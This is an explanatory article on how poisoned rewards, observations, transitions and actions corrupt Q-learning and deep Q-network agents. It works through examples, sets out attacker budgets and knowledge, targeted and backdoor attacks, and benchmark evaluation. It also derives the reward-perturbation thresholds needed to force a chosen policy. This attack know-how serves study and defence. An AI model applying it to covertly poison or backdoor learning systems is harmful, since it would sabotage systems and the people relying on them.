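# How corrupted training data and rewards degrade value-based reinforcement learning agents

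## How value-based agents learn and where corrupted data enters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A value-based agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run and takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the classic value-based method, and the deep Q-network, or DQN, is the version that made it work on Atari video games. The agent learns its estimates from the situations and rewards it meets in training. Anyone who can change these can therefore change what the agent ends up doing, which researchers call *poisoning*.

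Supervised learning has the same problem when an attacker adds mislabelled examples to a training set, but a reinforcement learning agent usually gathers its own data as it learns. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) note in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that this long interaction with an environment gives an attacker many chances to attack. It also makes attacks harder, because the attacker must act before the later data exist, and a poisoned agent behaves differently and so collects different experience.

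### One game and one update

An agent plays a game in a corridor of three squares. It starts on square 1, and on every square it has two actions: step right, or leave through a side door. Leaving earns 0.5 points and ends the game. Stepping right earns nothing on squares 1 and 2; on square 3 it opens a chest, earns 1 point and ends the game. The agent's current square is the *state*, the points it receives after each action are the *reward*, one game from start to finish is an *episode*, and a rule that picks an action in every state is a *policy*. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. A game with this structure is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP).

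Agents usually give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping right towards the chest is worth 1 on square 3, 0.9 on square 2 and 0.81 on square 1. All three values are higher than the 0.5 for leaving, so the best policy is always to step right.

Those numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the DQN, start from an identity that the true Q-values obey, the Bellman equation:

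Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over whatever chance the game contains. Q-learning turns the identity into a rule for correcting estimates. After every step the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

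The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). When a step ends the game, there is no next state, so the target is the reward r alone.

Suppose that partway through training, with α = 0.5, the estimates are 0.8 for stepping right on square 3, 0.6 for stepping right on square 2, and the correct 0.5 for leaving. The agent steps right on square 3 and receives the true reward of 1, so its estimate for that step rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. The next time it steps from square 2 to square 3, it receives no reward, but the best Q-value on square 3 is now 0.9. The chest's value therefore moves back one square, and the estimate for stepping right on square 2 rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6) = 0.705.

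If an attacker now replaces the reward of 1 with −1 once, the estimate on square 3 falls to 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.8) = −0.1, and leaving becomes the best action there. After the next step from square 2, the estimate on that square is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6) = 0.525. After one more it is 0.4875, which is below the 0.5 for leaving, so the agent leaves on square 2 as well. It then does the same on square 1, as the estimate for stepping right there drifts to 0.45. The single false reward has cut the return from 1 to 0.5 and changed the agent's behaviour on two squares where every reward was genuine.

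The maximum in the update affects falsely low and falsely high rewards differently. A falsely low reward can reduce the next state's best Q-value only to that of the second-best action, here 0.5. But the agent then stops choosing the underrated action, so it no longer collects the rewards that would correct the estimate. The maximum does not limit a falsely high reward in this way. Once the reward makes its action look best, the update passes the whole inflated value back to earlier states. However, the agent keeps choosing that action, so true rewards bring the estimate down again if the attack stops. Discounting limits the effect in both directions, since changing each reward by at most δ can shift the true Q-values by at most δ/(1 − γ).

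### What a deep Q-network adds

A table with one entry for each state and action is enough for the corridor. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so the DQN replaces it with a neural network. Mnih and colleagues' network takes the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the estimate.

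Errors can spread through the shared weights in a way they can't in the table, because an update for one screen also changes the estimates for others. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed on a toy problem how badly rare outliers can disrupt learning. They trained a small network to output numbers between 0 and 1,023 and inserted a target of 65,535 once every thousand samples. Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate so small that the network barely improved its predictions of the ordinary numbers between outliers. An occasional enormous false reward would cause much the same problem for a DQN.

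**Exploration.** An agent that always took its highest-rated action would never return to the chest. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. Two visits to the chest with the true reward would lift the estimate on square 3 from −0.1 to 0.45 and then to 0.725, enough to make stepping right the best action again. But with ε at 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the lower-rated one only 5% of the time. It has to do so three times in a row to get from square 1 to the chest, which happens about once in 8,000 episodes. False rewards that arrive late in training, far from the start of the game, should therefore be the hardest to unlearn. This follows from the arithmetic for the corridor but is a conjecture for a network playing Atari.

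Attackers can also exploit the agent's exploration strategy, which *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies as the weakness behind its reward attack. The paper contrasts this with attacks on observations, which exploit the way neural networks generalise.

**Replay memory.** A DQN stores each step as a *transition*, the tuple (s, a, r, s′), and trains on transitions drawn at random from this store. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million transitions and drew 32 for every update. Their algorithm adds one transition and makes one update per step, so each transition is drawn 32 times on average before newer ones replace it. False transitions are reused as often as true ones, and they stay in the memory after the attack ends.

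Mnih and colleagues used the memory partly to break feedback loops, in which the agent's current preference determines what data it sees and the data then reinforce the preference. By the same logic, the memory also dilutes a short burst of corruption with a large stock of older, uncorrupted experience. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, used the memory to explain why some DQN agents first got worse and then recovered while an attacker altered a fraction of their game frames. They suggested, as an intuitive interpretation, that the agent can adapt only after enough altered frames have built up in the memory for random draws to represent them properly. Their experiments varied the attack and the exploration method but not the memory, so the explanation remains untested.

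**Target network.** If the network that supplies max Q(s′, a′) changed with every update, the targets would keep shifting during training. Since 2015, DQNs have computed targets from a second copy of the network that is refreshed only at intervals. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats each interval as one round of fitted Q-iteration, an older method in which all estimates move towards fixed targets before the targets change. In the corridor, this would slow the spread of the error. The false −1 would lower the estimate on square 3 immediately, on square 2 only after the next refresh, and on square 1 only after the refresh after that. The delay could give uncorrupted samples time to correct the estimate on square 3 before the error spreads. It could also keep corrupted estimates in the copy after the main network has recovered. We can only guess which effect is larger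 in practice, and the error may spread backwards faster through shared weights than through refreshes of the copy.

**Reward clipping.** Atari games score on very different scales. In *Pong* no reward exceeds 1, while in *Ms. Pac-Man* a single ghost can be worth 1,600. To train one agent design on all games, Mnih and colleagues (2013) set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. Later DQNs instead clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves fractions within that range unchanged. The two rules give the same result for whole-number game scores, but if an attacker inserts a false reward of 0.01 on a frame that had none, it stays 0.01 under the later rule and becomes 1 under the 2013 rule.

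Clipping limits corruption only if the attacker changes the reward before the agent clips it. The attacker can then shift the clipped reward by at most 2, the distance between −1 and +1. An attacker who changes the reward after clipping does not face this limit. Clipping would not have altered the corrupted rewards in the corridor example, because they were already within the range.

Clipping limits the size of false rewards, but it also discards information about true ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a clipped agent maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much, so it treats a ghost the same as a pellet worth 25 points. An attacker who changed a reward of 1,600 points to 25 would not affect such an agent, but one who added a single point to an empty frame would make that frame look as good as a ghost. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues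 more generally that clipping replaces the true objective with a simpler one. This helps when the two objectives agree but otherwise yields poor policies. They disagree in the corridor, where the 2013 rule raises the reward for leaving from 0.5 to 1, so even an agent with uncorrupted data would leave at once.

When van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents without clipping on 57 Atari games with true rewards, the typical size of a weight update varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude, compared with almost four with clipping. Replacing clipping with an automatic rescaling of the targets reduced the range to less than two orders of magnitude, and the agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. Rescaling can therefore also keep updates in a workable range, although the comparison did not include attacks on the agents.

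*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when rewards must stay within bounds, an attacker cannot force some target policies on the learner in some games by changing rewards alone, and must also change some of the agent's actions. With unbounded rewards, changing rewards alone always works against learners that learn at close to the fastest possible rate, and the total amount of tampering needed grows only about as the square root of training time. These proofs do not cover deep networks, so it is a guess that clipping rewards gives a DQN the same protection.

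### What an attacker can change and know

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, list the places where an adversary can reach a deep reinforcement learning agent: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory and the actuators that carry out its actions. In terms of the Q-learning update, the kinds of access that matter most for value-based agents are these:

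| The attacker changes | Effect on the update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward size | r is false, and so is the target | A recommender system never registers a user's click |
| Reward timing | A true reward goes to a later state and action | The points for a hit show up several frames late |
| Observations | The update applies to the wrong state, or the best next Q-value comes from the wrong state | An attacker alters pixels in a game frame |
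| Stored transitions | Any part of (s, a, r, s′) is false each time the memory supplies it | An intruder edits the replay memory between training sessions |
| Whole trajectories | A run of false steps is consistent from one step to the next | A contributor adds doctored recordings to a shared dataset |

Attackers can also corrupt the agent's actions. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker sits between the agent and the environment and replaces the agent's chosen action with another, so the agent credits its chosen action with the other action's results. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that most attacks target states and observations, and relatively few target rewards or actions.

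Every attack also needs an *attack budget*, a limit on how much the attacker may change, because an agent's vulnerability can only be judged relative to that limit. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training rounds the attacker may alter and the total change within a round. This distinction matters when comparing results, because a huge change to 1% of rewards and a small change to all of them are different threats, and a defence against one may give no protection against the other.

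What the attacker knows is harder to compare, because papers use the same words for different things. Behzadan and Munir distinguish knowledge of the agent (its algorithm, weights and reward function) from knowledge of the environment (how each action changes the state). Sun and colleagues call an attacker who knows both *omniscient*. Their *white-box* attacker knows only the learner and their *black-box* attacker knows neither, though both of these attackers can watch the agent interact with its environment. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), however, a white-box attacker is one who knows the environment's dynamics. A "black-box" attack may therefore rely on full knowledge of the learner in one paper and on none in another. An attacker can sometimes succeed without starting with either kind of knowledge. In *Reward Poisoning in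 Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such an attacker uses false rewards to make the agents explore on its behalf, then attacks nearly as efficiently as the best fully informed attacker.

Poisoning changes the policy an agent learns, so the attacker can leave before the agent is deployed. An *evasion* attack instead feeds misleading inputs to a trained agent without changing its policy, and normal behaviour returns when those inputs stop. Poisoning requires access to training, which *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes is not always feasible. Poisoning is also hard to detect. In supervised learning, a defender can look for a shift in the distribution of the training data, but Behzadan and Munir observe that an exploring agent shifts that distribution anyway.

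### Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks

The *clean return* J(π) of a policy π is the average return it earns in the unaltered game under the true rewards. Experimenters estimate it by letting the trained agent play. For any corruption c that the attack budget allows, π_c is the policy the agent learns under c.

In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker looks for the c that minimizes J(π_c). In a *targeted attack*, the attacker chooses a target policy π† and a set of states S†, then looks for the c that makes π_c(s) = π†(s) for as many states s in S† as possible. The *attack success rate* is the share of states in S† where the agent follows π†. Sun and colleagues define the targeted goal more generally as minimizing the distance between the learned policy and the target policy, under any measure of distance. S† can contain every state, so that the attacker targets the whole policy, or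 as little as one state. For example, the attacker might only want the agent to choose "leave" in square 2 of the corridor.

A targeted attack can succeed without lowering the agent's score. Wu and colleagues describe an evasion experiment on the game *Space Invaders* in which altered frames led a DQN to follow a chosen policy and substantially raised its score, almost to the average of Rainbow, a stronger agent. We therefore cannot tell from clean return alone whether a targeted attack has succeeded.

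A *backdoor* is a targeted result in which S† consists of the states that show a chosen signal, the *trigger*, such as a small patch in one corner of the screen. The attacker also requires that, without the trigger, the agent play about as well as one trained on honest data, so J(π_c) must stay close to the clean return of an unpoisoned agent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) defines backdoors by the same two conditions but plants one of its backdoors by editing a network's parameters after training, so a backdoor does not always come from poisoning.

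Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker who does not know the environment will usually find it harder to lower an agent's score than to impose a chosen policy. To lower the score, the attacker has to discover the worst way to play, which is as difficult as learning to play well, and then still has to lead the agent there. In their example, a short-sighted attacker sees that one action gives a smaller reward than another and steers the agent towards it, but some steps later that action leads to a much larger reward. However, an attacker who only wants a bad result does not need the worst policy. In most games, nearly any policy chosen without regard to the rules scores poorly, so the attacker can pick one, even at random, and impose it as a target. Such an attack uses the method of a targeted attack, but its aim is untargeted, and its success is measured by the clean return.

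## How damage is measured on benchmark games

Researchers can measure a clean return only in games where they can read the true score. Many studies of poisoned deep Q-networks use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) for this. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes how ALE is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. On every frame, the agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and picks one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame.

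### The games and their scales

Four games recur in poisoning studies. In *Pong*, the agent tries to bat a ball past an opponent until one side has 21 points, and the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's. In *Breakout*, it bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In *Q\*bert*, it controls a creature that changes the colour of cubes by hopping around a pyramid, and can fall off the edge. In *Freeway*, it guides a chicken across a busy road and scores one point per crossing within a fixed time.

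| Game | Random player | Professional human | Unattacked DQN | Top score among strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 21 |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 30.5 | 35.1 | 864 |
| *Q\*bert* | 163.9 | 13,455 | 9,875.5 | 777,071 |
| *Freeway* | 0.0 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 34 |

The random and human scores are a standard set that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports the DQN scores, which are averages over five training runs of 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of play per run. The last column gives the best result among three later agents compared in *Agent57* (2020).

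A random *Pong* player already loses almost every point, so no attack can push an agent much below random play. The same is true of *Freeway*, where random play earns the lowest possible score. Scores in *Breakout* and *Q\*bert* can go far higher. The human record for *Q\*bert* in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) is 2.4 million points. A loss of 5,000 points is negligible on that scale but would halve the score of the DQN in the table.

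Researchers also often use small control tasks, where the state is a handful of numbers and training takes minutes. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 200 or 500 depending on the version. A random player lasts about 20 steps. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the top or 200 steps have passed. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm to raise its end above a line, and again loses 1 point per step, with a limit of 500 steps. In LunarLander, the agent gains points for approaching a pad and landing softly, and loses points for burning fuel and crashing. By convention, an average score of 200 counts as solving it.

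In MountainCar, a random player almost always scores −200, the worst possible score. An unattacked agent that has not yet found the hilltop also scores −200. A score of −200 under attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack did damage, unless unattacked agents reliably do better after the same amount of training.

### Why game settings change the scores

The emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in the game *Asterix*, compared with 3,501 for a DQN.

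They then added *sticky actions*, where on every frame the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while the DQN's fell only to 3,123. In a deterministic game, an attack could do damage by knocking the agent off a memorised sequence, and it might do less damage to an agent that reacts to what it sees. This is less of a concern for results with sticky actions.

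Scores also depend on other settings. Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, and others only when the game is over. Agents may repeat each chosen action for four frames or for five, and evaluators may cut games off after five minutes. *Breakout* alone has 12 game modes in the newer ALE. Machado and colleagues found that their DQN scored lower under their own protocol than in earlier published results in *Breakout*, *Pong* and one other game. An attacked agent therefore needs to be compared with an unattacked one trained under the same settings, not with a score copied from another paper.

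### True and observed rewards

Under reward poisoning, the rewards an agent observes can make it look more successful than it is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem with a corruption function C. In a state s with true reward r, the agent observes C(s, r), which may differ from r.

One study tested Q-learning in a world of 25 tiles. An empty tile gave a reward of 0.1, walking into a wall gave 0, and one goal tile gave 0.9. On one corrupt tile, the agent observed a reward of 1, although the true reward was 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it took random actions 10% of the time. The world never reset. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, the agent's average observed reward per step was 0.923, while its average true reward was 0.0085.

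Observed and true rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so the gap between the two averages is the share of time the agent spent there, about 91%. The remaining 9% of its steps received about 0.1 each, the reward for an empty tile, so it almost never collected the goal. It would have received more than ten times as much true reward by standing on any empty tile. With four goal tiles instead of one, the results were nearly the same (0.924 observed, 0.0092 true).

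The corruption here was a fixed fault on one tile, not the work of an adversary. Even so, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent cannot detect such a fault from its rewards without some assumption about the corruption. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a second in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves identically, which means that the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The evaluator therefore has to get the true rewards from a source other than the rewards the agent observes.

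Damage is easy to measure in Atari games because the emulator still has the real score. The evaluator stops training, removes the attacker, lets the agent play and records the score. If the attacker stays active during these games, a low score may reflect disturbed play rather than damaged learning.

### Five ways to score the same attack

Suppose that two DQNs learn *Breakout*, one of them under attack, and that an evaluator measures their clean return four times during training. These scores are invented:

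| Clean return after | 10M frames | 20M frames | 30M frames | 40M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked agent | 100 | 250 | 330 | 350 |
| Attacked agent | 100 | 240 | 120 | 35 |

The most direct measure is the *clean return of the final policy*, which falls from 350 to 35. It describes the agent that someone would deploy, but it leaves out the training history. The attacked agent here was nearly normal at 20 million frames, while another agent could end at 35 without ever having learned anything. The measure also depends on when training stops. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of DQN agents varied more from run to run when measured at only the last checkpoint than when averaged over the last few. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging returns over the last 100 training episodes and reporting this average at several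 points in training. For a poisoned agent, the average must use true rewards, and it still includes the effect of any disturbance the attacker causes during play.

Scoring the *best policy found during training* instead gives 240 for the attacked agent and 350 for the other. Most of the measured damage disappears because the attacked agent peaked before it collapsed. The maximum is also biased upwards, since some of the many noisy evaluations will score high by chance. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that on one Atari benchmark, the choice between final and maximum scores changed the results by more than the real difference between the algorithms being compared.

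The *area under the learning curve* reflects every stage of training. When evaluations are equally spaced, it amounts to their average, which here is 257.5 for the unattacked agent and 123.75 for the attacked one. A high early peak can therefore offset a late collapse. In *Centipede*, Machado and colleagues tested a simpler learner with hand-designed features as an alternative to the DQN. It averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but 1,189 after 200 million. The DQN finished higher, at 2,839, but had a much smaller area.

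Raw scores are hard to compare across games, and percentages do not solve this. An agent that goes from 15 to −15 in *Pong* has lost 200% of its score, which means nothing. *Normalised loss* instead measures the damage as a share of what the agent had learned beyond random play:

L = (J_clean − J_attacked) / (J_clean − J_random)

A loss of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the agent plays no better than at random. The *Pong* agent's loss is 30 / 35.7 = 0.84. The attacked *Breakout* agent's final loss is (350 − 35) / (350 − 1.7) = 0.90. Its loss is 0.32 if the evaluator uses the best policy and 0.52 if the evaluator uses the area under the curve, so three papers could report mild, moderate or near-total damage from the same training run.

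An agent with a high loss under this formula can still play well. At a loss of 0.90, the agent's score of 35 is still above the professional human's 30.5. The formula also exaggerates small differences when the unattacked agent has barely learned, because the denominator is then tiny. Machado and colleagues' DQN averaged −15.9 in *Pong* after 10 million frames, only 4.8 points above random play, so a difference of 2.4 points would count as a loss of 0.50.

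Some papers divide by a human score instead, so the result depends on which human score is used. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 12,085 for a human at *Q\*bert*, while another list gives 13,455. If random play counts as 0%, the DQN's score of 9,875.5 is 81% of human level using the first figure and 73% using the second.

For a targeted attack, evaluators report the *attack success rate*. Suppose the attacker wants the paddle to stay still whenever the ball is on the left, and the attacked agent does this in 90% of such states. If an unattacked agent already does it in 30% of them, the attack accounts for only 60 percentage points. An agent whose paddle never moves would have a success rate of 100% and a clean return close to zero. Evaluators therefore need to report the clean return as well, especially for a backdoor. The success rate also depends on which states the evaluator counts.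 If the evaluator counts only states that the attacked agent reaches, an agent that loses the ball early is tested mostly on the first seconds of the game.

### Budgets and controls

Researchers state attack budgets in different units. One attacker may change every reward by up to 0.1, which is a per-step limit. Another may change 1% of stored transitions by any amount, and a third may replace 1% of the recorded games in a dataset, which is a per-trajectory limit. The conversion between these units depends on the game and the data.

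Suppose a dataset has 1,000 recorded games, of which 990 last 200 steps and ten last 2,000. An attacker who replaces the ten long games changes 1% of the trajectories but about 9% of the transitions. With a budget of 1% of the transitions, or 2,180, the attacker could instead corrupt at least one step in every game. A certified lower bound on the return therefore holds only for attack budgets measured in the same unit as the certificate, whether trajectories or transitions.

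The same percentage limit on changes also allows more damage in some games than in others. Bellemare and colleagues note that a game of Atari *Pong* can easily last 10,000 time steps. If those are frames and the agent acts every fourth one, it makes 2,500 decisions, and a 1% limit allows 25 changes. That is enough to falsify every point of a 21–0 win, since only the points carry a reward. In CartPole every step carries a reward, so 1% of a 500-step game is only five rewards. Some papers count frames as steps, and others count decisions.

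Besides a clear budget, the experiment needs two controls. The first is an unattacked agent with the same code, settings and length of training. DQNs can get worse without an attacker. In Machado and colleagues' runs, the average *Breakout* score rose from 14.2 at 10 million frames to 75.1 at 50 million, then fell to 57.9 at 100 million and 35.1 at 200 million. Someone who compared an attacked agent's final score with its own earlier peak could blame the attacker for a drop like this.

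The second control is an agent whose training data contain random changes of the same number and size. It separates the effect of the attacker's method from the effect of bad data in general. If random corruption left the invented *Breakout* agent with a score of 300, its loss would be 0.14, and the attacker's choices would explain most of the attack's 0.90 loss. If the score fell to 40 instead, the loss would be 0.89, and the attack would have done almost no more damage than random corruption.

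### How many runs are enough

Two agents with the same code and settings can get very different scores because their starting weights, exploration and order of replayed transitions are random. Researchers therefore repeat training with different *seeds*, the numbers that start the random number generator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. The original DQN results came from a single run per game, according to Machado and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were usual in 2021. Researchers do so few runs because training takes a lot of computing time. Five runs on 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

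Few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Machado and colleagues' *Breakout* average of 35.1 has a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, the standard deviation shows how much single runs vary, while a confidence interval shows how uncertain their average is. The textbook's formula for a 95% interval is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n the number of runs and t a factor that grows as n shrinks. For five runs t is 2.78, so the interval is 35.1 ± 28, or roughly 7 to 63. An attacked average of 20 would lie well inside it. The common shortcut of using 1.96 for t gives 15 to 55, which is too narrow for so few runs.

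Three runs can give almost no information about an agent's score on a single game. *MHWA* (2026) reports that a new Atari agent scored 7,800, 24,000 and 25,500 on *Star Gunner* with three different seeds. The same formula gives an interval from below zero to above 43,000. *CRAX* (2026) tested how intervals shrink as seeds are added by training agents with 20 seeds on eight simulated control tasks. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank little after that. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. These were different algorithms on different tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to DQNs on Atari, but five runs look like a sensible minimum because three can produce a misleadingly narrow interval.

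An attack study could also get more from its runs by giving attacked and unattacked agents the same seeds and averaging the differences between matching runs, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* did with 50 seeds for every version of its agent. This probably helps most in small tasks, since an attacked DQN soon plays different games from the unattacked one and the shared seed then matters less. Testing an attack on four games at five budgets involves 20 comparisons, and at the usual 95% level these would produce about one false alarm on average even if the attack did nothing. The textbook suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, here lowering it from 5% to 0.25% for each.

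To summarise results across many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the normalised scores from all runs on all games after the lowest and highest quarters are dropped. This prevents a few games with very high scores from dominating the result, as they can with an ordinary mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports human-normalised scores for a DQN on 56 Atari games, with a mean of 9.49, an interquartile mean of 1.89 and a median of 1.77. Agarwal and colleagues show that the median needs far more runs than the interquartile mean to give a reliable estimate. On the benchmark they studied, even 50 runs left substantial uncertainty in the median.

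The interval around the interquartile mean comes from a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, a program draws runs at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then recalculates the interquartile mean, repeats this process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs per game, this range is too narrow.

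The interquartile mean suits comparisons between learning algorithms better than studies of attacks. Suppose an attacker poisons eight *Breakout* agents, two of which end at 2 points and six at 350. The interquartile mean drops both ruined agents, so it is 350 and hides the damage, while the ordinary average is 263. An attack that only sometimes works is still a threat, so a study of poisoning should also publish the score of every run.

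## Bounded reward changes against tabular Q-learning

When an agent keeps its Q-values in a table, we can calculate how much harm false rewards of a given size can do, rather than estimate it from a few training runs. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) does this for an attacker who sits between the game and a Q-learning agent. The attacker knows the rules of the game and the agent's learning rule. After every step, the attacker sees the state, the action, the next state, the true reward and the agent's whole Q-table, then adds a number δ to the reward. This number can be positive or negative, but its size cannot exceed a fixed budget Δ.

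The attacker wants the agent to prefer particular actions, the target policy, in a set of target states, and counts the steps on which the agent's preferred action differs from that policy in at least one of those states. Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the expected count over an endless run is finite, so the agent must at some point adopt the target policy and keep it.

### How far false rewards can move the Q-values

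Because of discounting, fixed reward changes of at most Δ shift the true Q-values by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). But if an attacker varies the changes over time, the agent doesn't have a single altered task to learn, and the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues get round this by comparing the agent with two imaginary learners that start from the same Q-table and go through exactly the same states and actions. The high learner always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the low learner always receives the true reward minus Δ. Suppose that before some step, none of the agent's estimates is above the high learner's. The agent's next reward is no higher than the high learner's, and neither is its best next Q-value, so its updated estimate is no higher either. The same argument keeps the agent's estimates at or above the low learner's. Both imaginary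 learners face an unchanging game, so their estimates converge, and the agent's eventually stay between the two limits:

Q\*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q\*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Its learning rate must also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. An attacker who always adds Δ to the reward reaches the upper limit in a game that never ends. In a game that ends, the shift is smaller because the changes add up over fewer steps.

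### The safety threshold and the attack threshold

At worst, an attack lowers the best action's Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The best action therefore stays on top as long as the gap between them is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ). Applying this to the state with the smallest gap gives the *safety threshold*:

Δ_safe = (1 − γ)/2 × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state)

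Below this budget, the agent learns the optimal policy whatever the attacker does. Zhang and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for a particular target policy, with a limit based instead on the largest gap in value between the best action and the target action. Below that limit, the attacker fails in at least one target state but may still disturb the agent elsewhere.

To find a budget that is certainly large enough, they work backwards from the Q-table the attacker wants. They raise the true Q-value of every target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower those of the other actions in the target states by the same amount. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the rewards for which this new table Q′ would be correct:

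r′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[max Q′(s′, a′)]

These rewards differ from the true ones by at most Δ/(1 + γ) from the first term and γΔ/(1 + γ) from the second, which together make exactly Δ. The attacker can therefore afford them, and the agent learns Q′. The target action comes out on top if 2Δ/(1 + γ) is more than the amount by which it originally trailed, which gives the *attack threshold*:

Δ_attack = (1 + γ)/2 × (largest amount by which a target action trails the best other action)

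### An example with two actions

Suppose a game has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 0.8, both lead back to the same state, and γ is 0.9. Always taking A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking B once and A from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The gap is 0.2, so the safety threshold is 0.1 × 0.2/2 = 0.01. If the attacker wants the agent to choose B, the attack threshold is 1.9 × 0.2/2 = 0.19.

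However, an attack much smaller than 0.19 works. If the attacker always subtracts 0.101 from A's reward and adds 0.101 to B's, the agent receives 0.899 for A and 0.901 for B, so it learns to prefer B.

| Budget per reward | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | The agent learns to choose A, as the safety threshold guarantees |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | No attack can make the agent choose B for good, but some can make it waver |
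| 0.1 to 0.19 | A constant change makes the agent choose B, although the general theorem does not guarantee it |
| Above 0.19 | The theorem guarantees that an attack can make the agent choose B |

The attack threshold is nearly twice the budget the attacker needs because the construction keeps the Q-values centred on the true ones. At a budget of 0.19, it sets both Q-values to 9.9, which corresponds to a reward of 0.99 for each action. The attacker raises B's reward by 0.19 and lowers A's by only 0.01, instead of changing each by 0.10.

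The safety threshold is stricter than necessary because it guards against an attacker who lowers A's value by 10Δ and raises B's by 10Δ at the same time. Each shift is possible alone, but not both together, because both actions lead back to the same state, so any change that raises the estimated future value after B also raises it after A.

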